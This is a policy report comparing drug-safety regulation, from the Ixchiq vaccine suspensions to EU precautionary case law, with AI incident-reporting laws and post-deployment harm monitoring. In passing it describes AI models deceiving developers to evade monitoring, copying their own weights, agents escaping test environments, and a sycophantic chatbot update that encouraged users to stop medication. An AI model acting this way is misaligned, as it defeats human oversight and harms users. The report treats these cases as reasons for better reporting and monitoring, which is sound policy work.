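Ixchiq, made by the French company Valneva, is a vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that causes fever and severe joint pain. It contains a live, weakened form of the virus. The FDA approved it in November 2023 because it produced antibodies, before any study had shown that it prevents the disease. The EU approved it in June 2024. About 3,500 people received it in the main trials, and 1.6% of them had a severe reaction resembling chikungunya, compared with none of those given a placebo.

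In spring 2025, health workers were vaccinating people during an outbreak on the French island of La Réunion when some people, mostly over 65, were reported to have become seriously ill after being vaccinated. The vaccine's trials had included few people of that age.

| 2025 | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | CDC presents six serious US reports | |
| 5 to 7 May | | Review opens; EMA announces a temporary ban for people 65 and over (17 serious cases, 2 deaths) |
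| 9 May | FDA and CDC recommend a pause for people 60 and over (same 17 cases) | |
| 16 May | FDA tells Valneva to change the label | |
| 11 July | | PRAC's recommendation to lift the ban |
| 6 August | FDA ends the pause and approves the new label (28 cases) | |
| 15 August | FDA finds four more serious reports | |
| 21 August | FDA asks Valneva to stop distribution voluntarily | |
| 22 August | FDA suspends the licence (32 cases, 3 deaths) | |
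| 12 September | | Commission adopts its final decision and the ban ends (28 cases, 3 deaths) |

Both regulators acted quickly in May without claiming to know the cause. The EMA (2025) stated that nobody had yet established how the illnesses related to the vaccine. Their exact frequency was also unknown. In May, the EMA put the number of doses used worldwide at 43,400, but its September notice, *Ixchiq* (2025), gave about 36,000 for the start of the same review. The figure in the FDA's (2025) pause notice was 80,000, but this covered doses distributed, not necessarily used. The 17 cases therefore amount to between one in 2,100 doses and one in 4,700, depending on the figure used.

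European authorities took almost as long to put the decision to lift the ban into effect as they did to complete the assessment behind it. PRAC made its recommendation 65 days after the ban was announced, and the Commission issued its decision 63 days later. The EMA concluded that older people might benefit most from the vaccine, since chikungunya is most dangerous to them, and that people of any age should have it only if they faced a significant risk of infection.

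The FDA had taken a similar position on 6 August, with a label advising most US travellers against the vaccine. Sixteen days later it suspended the licence. Vinayak Prasad, head of the agency's vaccine centre, gave the reasons in *Suspension of Biologics License 1909*. The four new reports all came from abroad, and three concerned people of 70 or older. Prasad relied mainly on the fourth, a 55-year-old man with high blood pressure whose symptoms suggested meningitis or encephalitis. This was the seventh serious report in someone under 65, and Prasad took it as confirmation that the reaction could occur at any age.

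According to the FDA's suspension letter (2025), that report dated from 29 July, eight days before the agency approved the new label. The staff had used data only up to 16 July. A fresh search on the morning of the decision would have spared the agency a reversal, or at least started the argument sooner. The person in charge had also changed. Prasad's timeline lists a different official, George Tidmarsh, as acting director on 4 August. Under a "reasonable grounds" test, a new director can reach a different decision on nearly the same evidence.

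There was strong evidence that the vaccine could cause serious illness. Laboratory tests had found the vaccine strain in five patients, including a man of 84 who died of encephalitis. The two regulators differed over whether the benefit was worth the risk, and here the FDA's case depends heavily on one assumption. Its analysts compared, per 100,000 doses, the hospital admissions that the vaccine would prevent in travellers to an outbreak with the serious harms it would cause:

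| Stay and age | Admissions prevented | Harms assumed by the FDA | Harms at the reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 weeks, 12 to 64 | 7 | 485 | 21 |
| Up to 4 weeks, 65 and over | 37 | 250 | 136 |
| 6 months, 12 to 64 | 41 | 485 | 21 |
| 6 months, 65 and over | 220 | 250 | 136 |

The last column is calculated from the memo's count of reports and its estimate of doses given. Under the FDA's assumed rates, the vaccine does more harm than good in every row. At the reported rate, it does more good than harm for a six-month stay at either age. However, reports miss many cases, and if doctors had reported only half of them, the vaccine would do more harm than good in all four rows. The assumed rates are also higher for the young than for the old, while the reports show the opposite pattern. The results in all four rows depend on the assumption that the vaccine is 97% effective, which no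 study has confirmed.

The regulators were also protecting different people. About 85% of the US doses had gone to people under 65, and the label already described most US travellers as at low risk of exposure. The EU includes La Réunion, where residents, unlike travellers, could not avoid the outbreak by staying home. The regulators could reasonably make different decisions for these populations even if they agreed on the numbers.

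The US suspension never led to a final finding. Valneva sent the FDA a formal response and, according to Valneva (2026), was still waiting for further information in January, 150 days after the suspension. The FDA then imposed a clinical hold after one new case abroad, and the company gave up its US licence. In its revocation letter, the FDA (2026) released Valneva from the required follow-up studies, including a randomised trial that would have tracked severe reactions in at least 10,000 vaccinated people.

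Other countries still disagree. In February 2026 the UK regulator, the MHRA (2026), limited Ixchiq to adults under 60 without high blood pressure, heart disease, diabetes or chronic kidney disease. By October it had revoked the authorisation, based on data it already had, and Valneva (2026) said it would not appeal because UK sales were so low. The EU still allows the vaccine, though EMA's *Ixchiq* (2026) records a June opinion that narrows its use to people aged 12 and over at high risk of infection. Canada and Brazil also still allow it. Valneva reports that about 187,000 doses have been given worldwide, and that a Brazilian programme has vaccinated more than 61,000 people aged 18 to 59 without any new safety problem.

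### What it costs to act early or late

A pause can frighten people away from a product that would have helped them. In late April 2021, the health research group KFF found that 46% of American adults were confident that Johnson & Johnson's vaccine was safe, compared with 69% for Pfizer's and for Moderna's. The harm to confidence seems to have been mostly limited to Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. About two thirds of adults had received a COVID-19 vaccine or wanted one as soon as possible, slightly more than in March. Daily vaccinations fell after mid-April, but most of the people keenest to be vaccinated had already received a vaccine by then, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the pause caused.

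Europe's experience with the AstraZeneca vaccine was worse. After several countries suspended it in March 2021, YouGov found that 61% of people in France thought it unsafe, 18 points more than in February. The EMA said within days of the suspensions that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, but this did not reverse the loss of confidence.

Regulators can also lose public trust by staying silent about a product's drawbacks. In 2021, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues ran experiments in which more than 13,000 Americans and Danes read different descriptions of a vaccine. Describing its drawbacks openly made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing to take the vaccine. A regulator that expects to need the public's trust again has good reason to disclose a product's drawbacks,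 even if confidence in that product falls somewhat.

Patients can also lose a treatment they need. In February 2005, the makers of natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, suspended sales after two patients developed a rare brain infection and one of them died. Many patients were willing to accept that risk, and some told the FDA's advisers so. The FDA later judged the drug worth having, and it returned in June 2006 with compulsory registration and monitoring. By then, people with this disabling disease had gone without it for about 15 months.

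Even a warning can reduce treatment. In 2003 and 2004 the FDA warned that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts in young people. In a 2014 *BMJ* paper, Christine Lu and colleagues estimated that antidepressant use among adolescents then fell by 31% relative to the earlier trend, and that poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by 22%. Suicide deaths did not change. Critics replied that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts, so the evidence that attempts rose is weaker than the evidence that treatment fell.

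The clearest case of acting late is rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx. Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled the trials in order of date and found that the evidence available by the end of 2000 already showed about twice the risk of a heart attack. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, nearly four years later. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States over its whole time on the market. None of the early measures described here did nearly as much harm. But people count the victims of a dangerous drug more readily than the patients who went without a good one, so this comparison probably makes early action look better than it is.

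### How EU courts judge precautionary measures

A company can challenge a suspension in court, and EU judges have developed a fairly stable test for such cases. In *Artegodan* (2002), a case about the withdrawal of several slimming drugs, the Court of First Instance held that an authority may act before the scientific uncertainty is resolved, but it must produce solid and convincing evidence that raises reasonable doubts about a medicine's safety or effectiveness.

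The Commission still lost, because an earlier review of the same data had left the drugs on sale and the judges would not accept a change of medical opinion without new evidence. On appeal, the Court of Justice upheld the result on the narrower ground that the Commission had lacked the power to act. In another 2002 judgment, *Pfizer Animal Health*, the lower court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed but said that a purely hypothetical risk would not have been enough.

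*Acino* shows that the EU courts may require little evidence of injury. Inspectors had found serious breaches of manufacturing rules at an Indian factory that made clopidogrel, a drug that prevents clots, and the Commission barred products containing the factory's clopidogrel from the market. The company objected that nobody had shown harm to patients, but the courts sided with the Commission in 2013 and again on appeal in 2014, because the breaches gave reasonable grounds to doubt the drug's quality.

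Judges leave the scientific assessment largely to the authority and look for obvious errors, ignored evidence, missing reasons and measures that go further than necessary. A company can ask a court to suspend a measure until judgment. It must show a plausible case and a risk of serious, irreparable damage, and the court weighs both sides' interests. In *Cambridge Healthcare Supplies* (2001), the President of the Court of Justice held that public health must take precedence over economic considerations. An EU regulator that has documented its reasons can therefore expect its measure to stay in force during the lawsuit.

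American regulators are less certain that their suspensions will hold up in court. The law firm Morgan Lewis expects companies to challenge suspensions as arbitrary, and cites a recent federal appeals court ruling that overturned the FDA's refusal to give the drug company Vanda a hearing.

### What makes these measures workable

Some simple arithmetic explains why regulators can reasonably act on weak evidence. Let *p* be the probability that the product causes the harm, *H* the daily harm if it does, and *L* the daily loss from restricting it, measured in the same units. If waiting would bring no new evidence, a restriction is worthwhile when

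*p* × *H* > *L*, or *p* > *L*/*H*

Suppose a drug may be causing 10 serious injuries a day, and withdrawing it from everyone would cause 2. The regulator should act if it thinks the drug is more than 20% likely to be responsible. Now suppose that 9 of the 10 injuries are in people over 65, and that stopping treatment for them alone would cause 0.5 injuries a day. The threshold falls to 0.5/9, or about 6%. A narrow measure is therefore justified on much weaker evidence than a broad one. Age limits, for example, allowed both regulators to act on Ixchiq after 17 reports. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine was easy to pause for everyone because it accounted for fewer than 5% of US doses and people could get another vaccine instead.

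Both *p* and *L* change as evidence arrives, so a restriction also needs a fixed review date. The Johnson & Johnson pause lasted ten days because the advisers met again that soon. PRAC has a 60-day deadline. The United States suspended Ixchiq without setting a review date, which left the company waiting for an answer, with little reason to keep fighting for a small market.

After a regulator acts early, a full assessment has to follow, even if the company has left the market by then. When Valneva gave up the US licence for its vaccine, the FDA could no longer require the trial that could have settled how dangerous the vaccine is. The EU's urgent procedure partly addresses this problem, because a review starts when a company decides to stop selling a medicine for safety reasons. An AI regulator would need a similar rule, because developers replace their models every few months whether or not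 anyone is investigating them.

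## What AI companies must report, and how soon

A drug company has 15 days to report a serious, unexpected harm, whether or not its product was the cause. AI companies now have reporting duties in the EU and California, and New York's are due to take effect in January 2027. The deadlines are about as short as those for drugs. But the laws differ widely in which events they cover, and each deadline starts only when the company learns of the event, which may be months after the harm occurred.

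### The rules side by side

The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general models, to report serious incidents and possible ways of correcting them "without undue delay" (European Union, 2024). Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and sets deadlines in days.

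The Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The definition appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

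Providers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Commitment 9 of the code sets deadlines in days for what the Act requires "without undue delay". In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover frontier models, which are those trained with the most computing power.

| Rule | Who reports | What | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity | Largest fine |
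|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Confidential | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Providers that signed | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Same as Article 55 | Confidential | None of its own; Article 55 fines apply |
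| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days | Authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office | Confidential | Set nationally; same as Article 55 if the AI Office supervises |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for imminent danger | Yearly summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
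| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | 72 hours | State | Yearly report | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Illinois lawmakers have taken up the same subject in SB 315.

### The Code's timetable

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set four deadlines for a company's first report, depending on the harm:

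- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out of secure storage;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

A company must report a harm if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to it, even indirectly. As with drug reports, filing is not an admission of wrongdoing. The first report describes the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The company can leave gaps if it notes what is missing. Its analysis of the root cause, including the model's output and the input that prompted it, can come later.

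The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. The Code defines an incident as resolved once the company has adopted corrective measures, but sets no deadline for adopting them. If the company adopted them 90 days after its first report, the final report could arrive 150 days after the first. At OpenAI's recent rate of one announced change every 13 days, the company would have changed its models about 11 times in that period.

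The Code is also vague on what a company must report about "the model involved". Under its glossary, one model can have many versions, with different tools or safeguards, and "model" can mean whichever versions the context requires. A careful company would identify the exact version, but the list of required information does not mention a snapshot date, a system prompt or the tools that were switched on. A US drug report, by contrast, includes the lot number. A company should already have these details, so adding them would take little work. Without them, the regulator may be unable to tell whether anyone still uses the version that did the harm.

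Article 73 does more than Commitment 9 to protect evidence. A provider investigating an incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Commitment 9 has no equivalent rule for general-purpose models, but it does require companies to keep incident records for at least five years. They must also start collecting such information before anything goes wrong, because they may otherwise lose or overwrite it.

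Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that has not signed must still obey Article 55, but it has no fixed deadline for reporting. The AI Office would have to argue in each case that a delay was "undue".

### What the Digital Omnibus did to Article 73

The EU had planned to apply most of its rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and postponed both the requirements for these systems and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

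The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not postpone Article 73 itself, which is in a different chapter of the Act, so the duty to report has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It probably binds nobody yet, because the rules that make a system high-risk do not yet apply. A regulator could read the text differently, but a company that did not report today would have a strong defence.

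Most systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will remain exempt until their design changes significantly. A product whose developer keeps replacing the underlying model could lose its exemption if such a replacement counts as a significant change.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. A company that makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it will usually report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this change among the office's new powers. After receiving a report, the office must promptly inform the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a system injures someone in Spain and the provider's representative is in Ireland, the office must tell the Irish authority, but the new paragraph does not mention the Spanish one.

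The Commission had until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on Article 73. It missed that date and published a draft on 26 September, inviting comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). The Commission still called the guidance a draft on its website in May 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared since.

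DLA Piper (2025) reported broad criticism from industry that the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined. The European Commission's draft guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), would help only providers of high-risk systems, because they expressly exclude reports under Article 55. For those reports, the Commission published a separate template on 4 November 2025 that follows the fields in Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

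For now, then, Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, is the EU duty that matters.

### The American rules

California's governor asked experts for advice, and in June 2025 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a system for reporting harms that appear after release. It argued that even perfect safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm, and that existing regulators could often act on such reports without new powers over AI. The governor signed SB 53 that September, and it took effect in January 2026.

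SB 53 covers far fewer events than the experts' reasoning might suggest. A developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

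Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident involving certain conduct, such as help with making a biological weapon, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

Suppose a chatbot gives a man wrong advice about his heart medicine and he dies. Under the EU's Code, the developer has ten days to report the death once it knows its model was involved. Under California's SB 53, it probably has nothing to report, because one death is far below the catastrophic threshold and the developer never lost control of the model. Suppose instead that thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt. The developer has five days to report the theft under the Code, but SB 53 requires no report unless death or injury follows.

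SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, according to the bill in Sidley's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers*. Their reports could include incidents that a developer has missed, but an outsider will seldom know which version of the model was involved.

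The law may also apply to few companies. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and companies rarely publish how much computing they use. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) found that on 26 January only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to qualify. Of the two, only OpenAI was known to be a "large" developer, and the state can fine only large developers. CalMatters (2025) put the maximum fine at $1 million for each violation of a developer's published safety framework, and the law sets the same limit for a failure to report. For a company of OpenAI's size, bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than these fines.

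New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets a much shorter deadline of 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

There seems to be no general federal duty to report AI incidents. Congress had not passed one when Gailmard, Spence and colleagues reviewed the law in 2025 for *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended sharing information about AI security threats but did not create a full reporting system. Some federal rules cover AI incidentally. For example, medical device makers must report malfunctions to the FDA, and companies testing self-driving cars must report crashes to the road safety regulator.

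### Why a report can arrive late or never

Under the Code, the clock starts when a company becomes aware of *its model's involvement* in an incident. Suppose a user dies after following a chatbot's advice. The family finds the conversation 40 days later and writes to the company on day 60, and staff confirm on day 75 that the chat was genuine. If the clock starts then, the report is due ten days later, on day 85. A report on that day would be on time, but on average OpenAI would have announced six changes since the death. The 15-day deadline for drug companies also doesn't count the time before the company learns of a case.

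A rule of this kind favours companies that do not look hard for incidents. The Code tries to correct for this by requiring companies to check police reports, news stories, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and business customers where to report problems. Article 73 goes a little further, because its deadline also starts if the deployer, the organisation using the system, learns of the incident before the provider does. If a hospital learned of an incident first, the deadline would start for the company that sold it the software, which gives the company a reason to ask its customers what has gone wrong.

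A better rule would start the clock when the company receives information that should make it suspect a reportable incident. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 included such a test, which allowed the 72-hour deadline to run from when a developer learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. In the example, the clock would have started on day 60, when the family wrote.

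Counting the Code's ten days from the family's letter would bring the report forward from day 85 to day 70. Cutting the deadline to three days instead would bring it forward only to day 78.

Most of the definitions also depend on harm that has already happened. Suppose a model recommends a dangerous dose for 500 patients and pharmacists catch every error. Under the Code, this is a near miss, meaning that a serious incident could have happened but did not. The developer must consider near misses when it assesses its model's risks, but it has to tell the AI Office about them only as supporting data in a report on a serious incident to which they seem connected. The regulator might therefore not learn of the 500 wrong doses until another one had injured someone.

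SB 53 makes two exceptions to this pattern, though neither would cover the pharmacists' case. Its rule on deceptive models applies even if no one is injured, and large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

Harm during development raises a further problem in the EU. Under *Recital 115* of the AI Act's preamble, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, providers should report serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use". But Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A recital can help a court interpret the law but cannot override an article, so it was debatable whether companies had to report the agents that broke out of test environments in summer 2026.

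The public may never see the reports. The AI Office must keep what it receives confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services must also limit which of its own staff can see reports about models that developers use internally. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a yearly report to the legislature, first due on 1 January 2027, but the law requires the office to anonymise and combine the information. Because the law covers so few companies, the office may have to leave out almost all detail to keep readers from guessing which company was involved.

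Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how a model helped an attacker could help another. But if a model has been giving dangerous doses, other hospitals that use it need to know, and so do rival developers whose models might have the same fault. All 11 American reporting systems that Gailmard and colleagues surveyed, including those for drugs, car defects and data breaches, give the public at least limited access to their data.

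### Compulsory reports for some events, voluntary for the rest

Gailmard and colleagues propose a two-tier reporting system. Core AI developers would have to report a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures, emergent malicious behaviour and security breaches. Everyone else, including users and companies that build products on the models, could report less severe harms voluntarily. The regulator would review the list regularly and lengthen it as its capacity grew. California lawmakers have done this with the state's data breach law, adding new kinds of sensitive information, such as biometric data.

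Developers know the most about how their models fail, but they may never hear what happened to a user afterwards. Users see the harm but can rarely explain it, so the proposal would collect reports from both. It would route them through existing agencies where possible. For example, a failure in a medical device would go to the FDA. These conclusions come from a review of 21 studies of American reporting systems. The California report made a similar recommendation, but it is not independent support, because Gailmard and Spence helped write both.

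A short compulsory list would keep the regulator from being flooded with reports. In the earlier hypothetical example, people use the model 20 million times a day. If one answer in 10,000 were harmful and the law required a report of each, the developer would have to file 2,000 reports a day, or 730,000 a year, nearly as many as the FDA received in 2011 for all drugs. Reporting only the serious harms would mean ten reports a day, which a small team could read.

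Drug regulators manage millions of reports using statistical screening and decades of experience, so volume alone doesn't rule out a broad reporting duty. But they built up to that volume gradually, and most of their reports follow a standard form. An AI regulator that started with a broad duty would receive thousands of loosely worded complaints before it had worked out how to sort them.

Broad reporting duties can also make companies less candid. A company that expects a lawsuit or a fine will have its lawyers trim every report to the legal minimum. It may also avoid investigating, since it does not have to report what it has not found. Employees have their own reasons to keep quiet, which is partly why SB 53 protects staff who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

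Aviation offers a partial answer. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report their own mistakes and near misses. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA cannot punish anyone, so people in the industry risk little by reporting to it honestly. Gailmard and colleagues credit the system with significantly improving aviation's safety culture.

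For AI, they suggest a similar safe harbour for companies that report promptly and openly, unless they were wilfully negligent. The comparison with aviation is weaker here because a pilot who reports a mistake is one employee with a licence to protect, whereas an AI developer designed the product and profits from it. If filing a report shielded it from penalties, the developer could report a known fault and keep selling the model. Some aviation reporting is also mandatory. Operators must report accidents, and Gailmard and colleagues list a separate system to which pilots and controllers must report near collisions in the air.

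AI regulation could borrow from NASA's system for reporting aviation safety incidents. The law could require developers to report a few narrowly defined near misses, such as a model getting past a safeguard against dangerous medical doses, and forbid the regulator from basing a fine on the report itself. Developers would lose this protection if they didn't fix the fault. NASA removes the reporter's name but keeps the type of aircraft, and an AI regulator would similarly need to keep the model's exact version on record.

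## How harm from a model version could be detected

A company can report a harm only after somebody has noticed it and linked it to a model. Evidence of harm after release comes from news stories, users' complaints, tests by outsiders, and the company's records of conversations. Those records are by far the fullest source, but regulators have to ask for them.

| Evidence | Who can see it | Does it identify the version? |
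|---|---|---|
| Public incident databases | Anyone | Rarely |
| Complaints on social media | Anyone | Rarely, since users see only a model name |
| Complaints to the company | The company | Yes, if it links them to its records |
| Automated analysis of conversations | The company | Yes |
| Outside testing | The testers, and the public if they publish | Usually in the API, seldom in a consumer app |
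| Monitoring under the Code of Practice | The company; the AI Office sees what the company reports or what it requests | Depends on the company's records |

### What the public can see

The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, collects accounts of alleged harms and near misses involving AI, mostly from news articles. Volunteers submit the articles, and editors check them and group those about the same event. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that the database held 962 incidents in March 2025. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at 1,460 by mid-2026.

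The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an automated monitor that uses a language model to sort news coverage into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and irrelevant stories. By mid-2026 the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. These totals are inflated because the software processes articles in four-day windows, so a story that newspapers return to weeks later can be counted as a second incident. The monitor also includes stories that describe no particular injury, such as the OECD's entry *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), which is about a company reorganisation.

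At the same time, both databases miss most harms. To appear in one, a harm must be noticed, recognised as an AI failure, recorded, made public, picked up by the database and judged to fit its definition. If half of the remaining cases passed each of these six stages, fewer than 2% would reach the database. The cases that are included are also unrepresentative. A shocking chatbot answer in English is much more likely to be included than a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes.

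The AI Incident Database was inspired by aviation, where investigators examine a crash and publish the causes. The database has no investigators, and news reports rarely contain enough technical detail to explain a failure. In 2023 its editors began recording official responses from the companies involved, but Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of new incidents had one. A regulator can learn from these databases that a type of harm exists, but not how common it is or which version caused it.

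### What companies and testers can see

A company that runs its own chatbot can search the conversations. In Anthropic's 2024 system, Clio, the Claude model summarises each conversation without personal details, then an algorithm groups similar summaries and Claude labels the groups. Staff can then discover uses that nobody had thought to look for. OpenAI's automated monitoring of flagged content, which detected the faulty o4-mini snapshot, works better for problems a company already knows how to recognise.

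However, the developer does not always have the conversations. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes the developer of a model from the host that runs it and the company that builds an application on it. For example, Mistral developed a model that Microsoft hosts for other companies. The host processes the conversations, but its customers expect it to keep them private. If people download a model and run it on their own computers, there may be no central record.

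Outsiders can detect changes in a model by giving each version the same test. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same questions. Its accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%. They could compare the two versions because OpenAI offered both as dated snapshots.

Repeated testing, like testing before release, is likely to miss rare harms. Testers can find them sooner by concentrating on risky topics, but then they can't tell how often such harms occur in ordinary use.

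Measure 3.5 of the EU's Code of Practice requires companies that signed it to keep monitoring their most capable models after release. Its suggested methods include collecting users' feedback, paying outsiders to find flaws and watching public forums for patterns of use. Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable model versions, with some exceptions. The measure is meant for systemic risks such as help with biological weapons, so a chatbot that occasionally recommends the wrong dose of a medicine may get little attention. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the Code does not specify how companies should analyse what they collect. Two companies could therefore both follow the measure and produce figures that can't be compared.

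### Separating more harm from more use

A rise in reported incidents may mean that models have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists have become more interested. Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for telling these explanations apart with public data.

The analyst first asks a precise question of the form "Among these people or conversations, exposed in this way, how many harms of this kind occur per year?" This defines a case before counting begins. The analyst then estimates the total harm and the exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for the harm to occur, in each of two consecutive periods.

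Each estimate gets a confidence tier:

- Tier 1: an authoritative source measures the quantity directly, as crash filings do for cars.
- Tier 2: the analyst combines several partial sources.
- Tier 3: experts suggest a plausible range.
- Tier 4: the analyst gives no estimate, because the experts disagree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result. Finally, the analyst divides harm by exposure and places the trend in one of four categories:

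| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the trends are too uncertain or too flat to categorize, the result is "unclassifiable". An escalating harm calls for urgent investigation, and a concentrating harm calls for protecting the people still exposed. The term "mitigating" can be too reassuring, because injuries may still be rising. For example, if use quadruples while injuries double, the risk per use halves.

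The paper's main case study examines how often AI encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in conversations where US users sought support for them. Incident databases provided little evidence. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles.

They therefore relied on figures that OpenAI published in October 2025. The company reported that about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also reported how often several versions of its models responded well in difficult conversations of this kind. The researchers applied both figures to all US chatbot users, whose number they estimated from user counts and web traffic.

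| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

This classified the trend as "mitigating", with medium confidence. The researchers then ran a simulation that allowed the harm estimates to be wrong by a factor of two and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. It gave a 58.6% probability that the trend was mitigating, 9.8% that it was escalating and 31.6% that it was unclassifiable.

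The classification depends heavily on OpenAI's own figures. The researchers applied the 0.15% to both years, so exposure tripled in their estimate only because the number of users tripled. The fall in the harmful share comes from OpenAI's finding that its newer models respond better. OpenAI measured this on conversations it described as challenging, so the totals of 2.4 and 4 million are probably too high. Other companies' chatbots may have improved more slowly, or not at all.

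The annual figures also don't show large differences between versions. The researchers assumed that 60% of responses were harmful until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after GPT-5 came out, and 8% after OpenAI updated that model in October. The 33% figure for the whole year matches none of these rates. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period. A version that was dangerous for two weeks would not stand out in the annual average, and public data are rarely detailed enough for estimates over shorter periods.

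Deliberate misuse is even harder to measure, because attackers don't identify themselves and their failed attempts go unrecorded. When the method was tried on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, both were unclassifiable.

### Collecting reports from the people affected

Users noticed that the April 2025 update to GPT-4o was overly agreeable before OpenAI understood how serious the problem was. They complained online that the chatbot endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI reversed the update about a week after its release. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that these complaints worked because the fault affected nearly everyone and produced funny or alarming screenshots. Complaints about a fault that harmed a small group and produced no striking screenshots would not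 spread in the same way.

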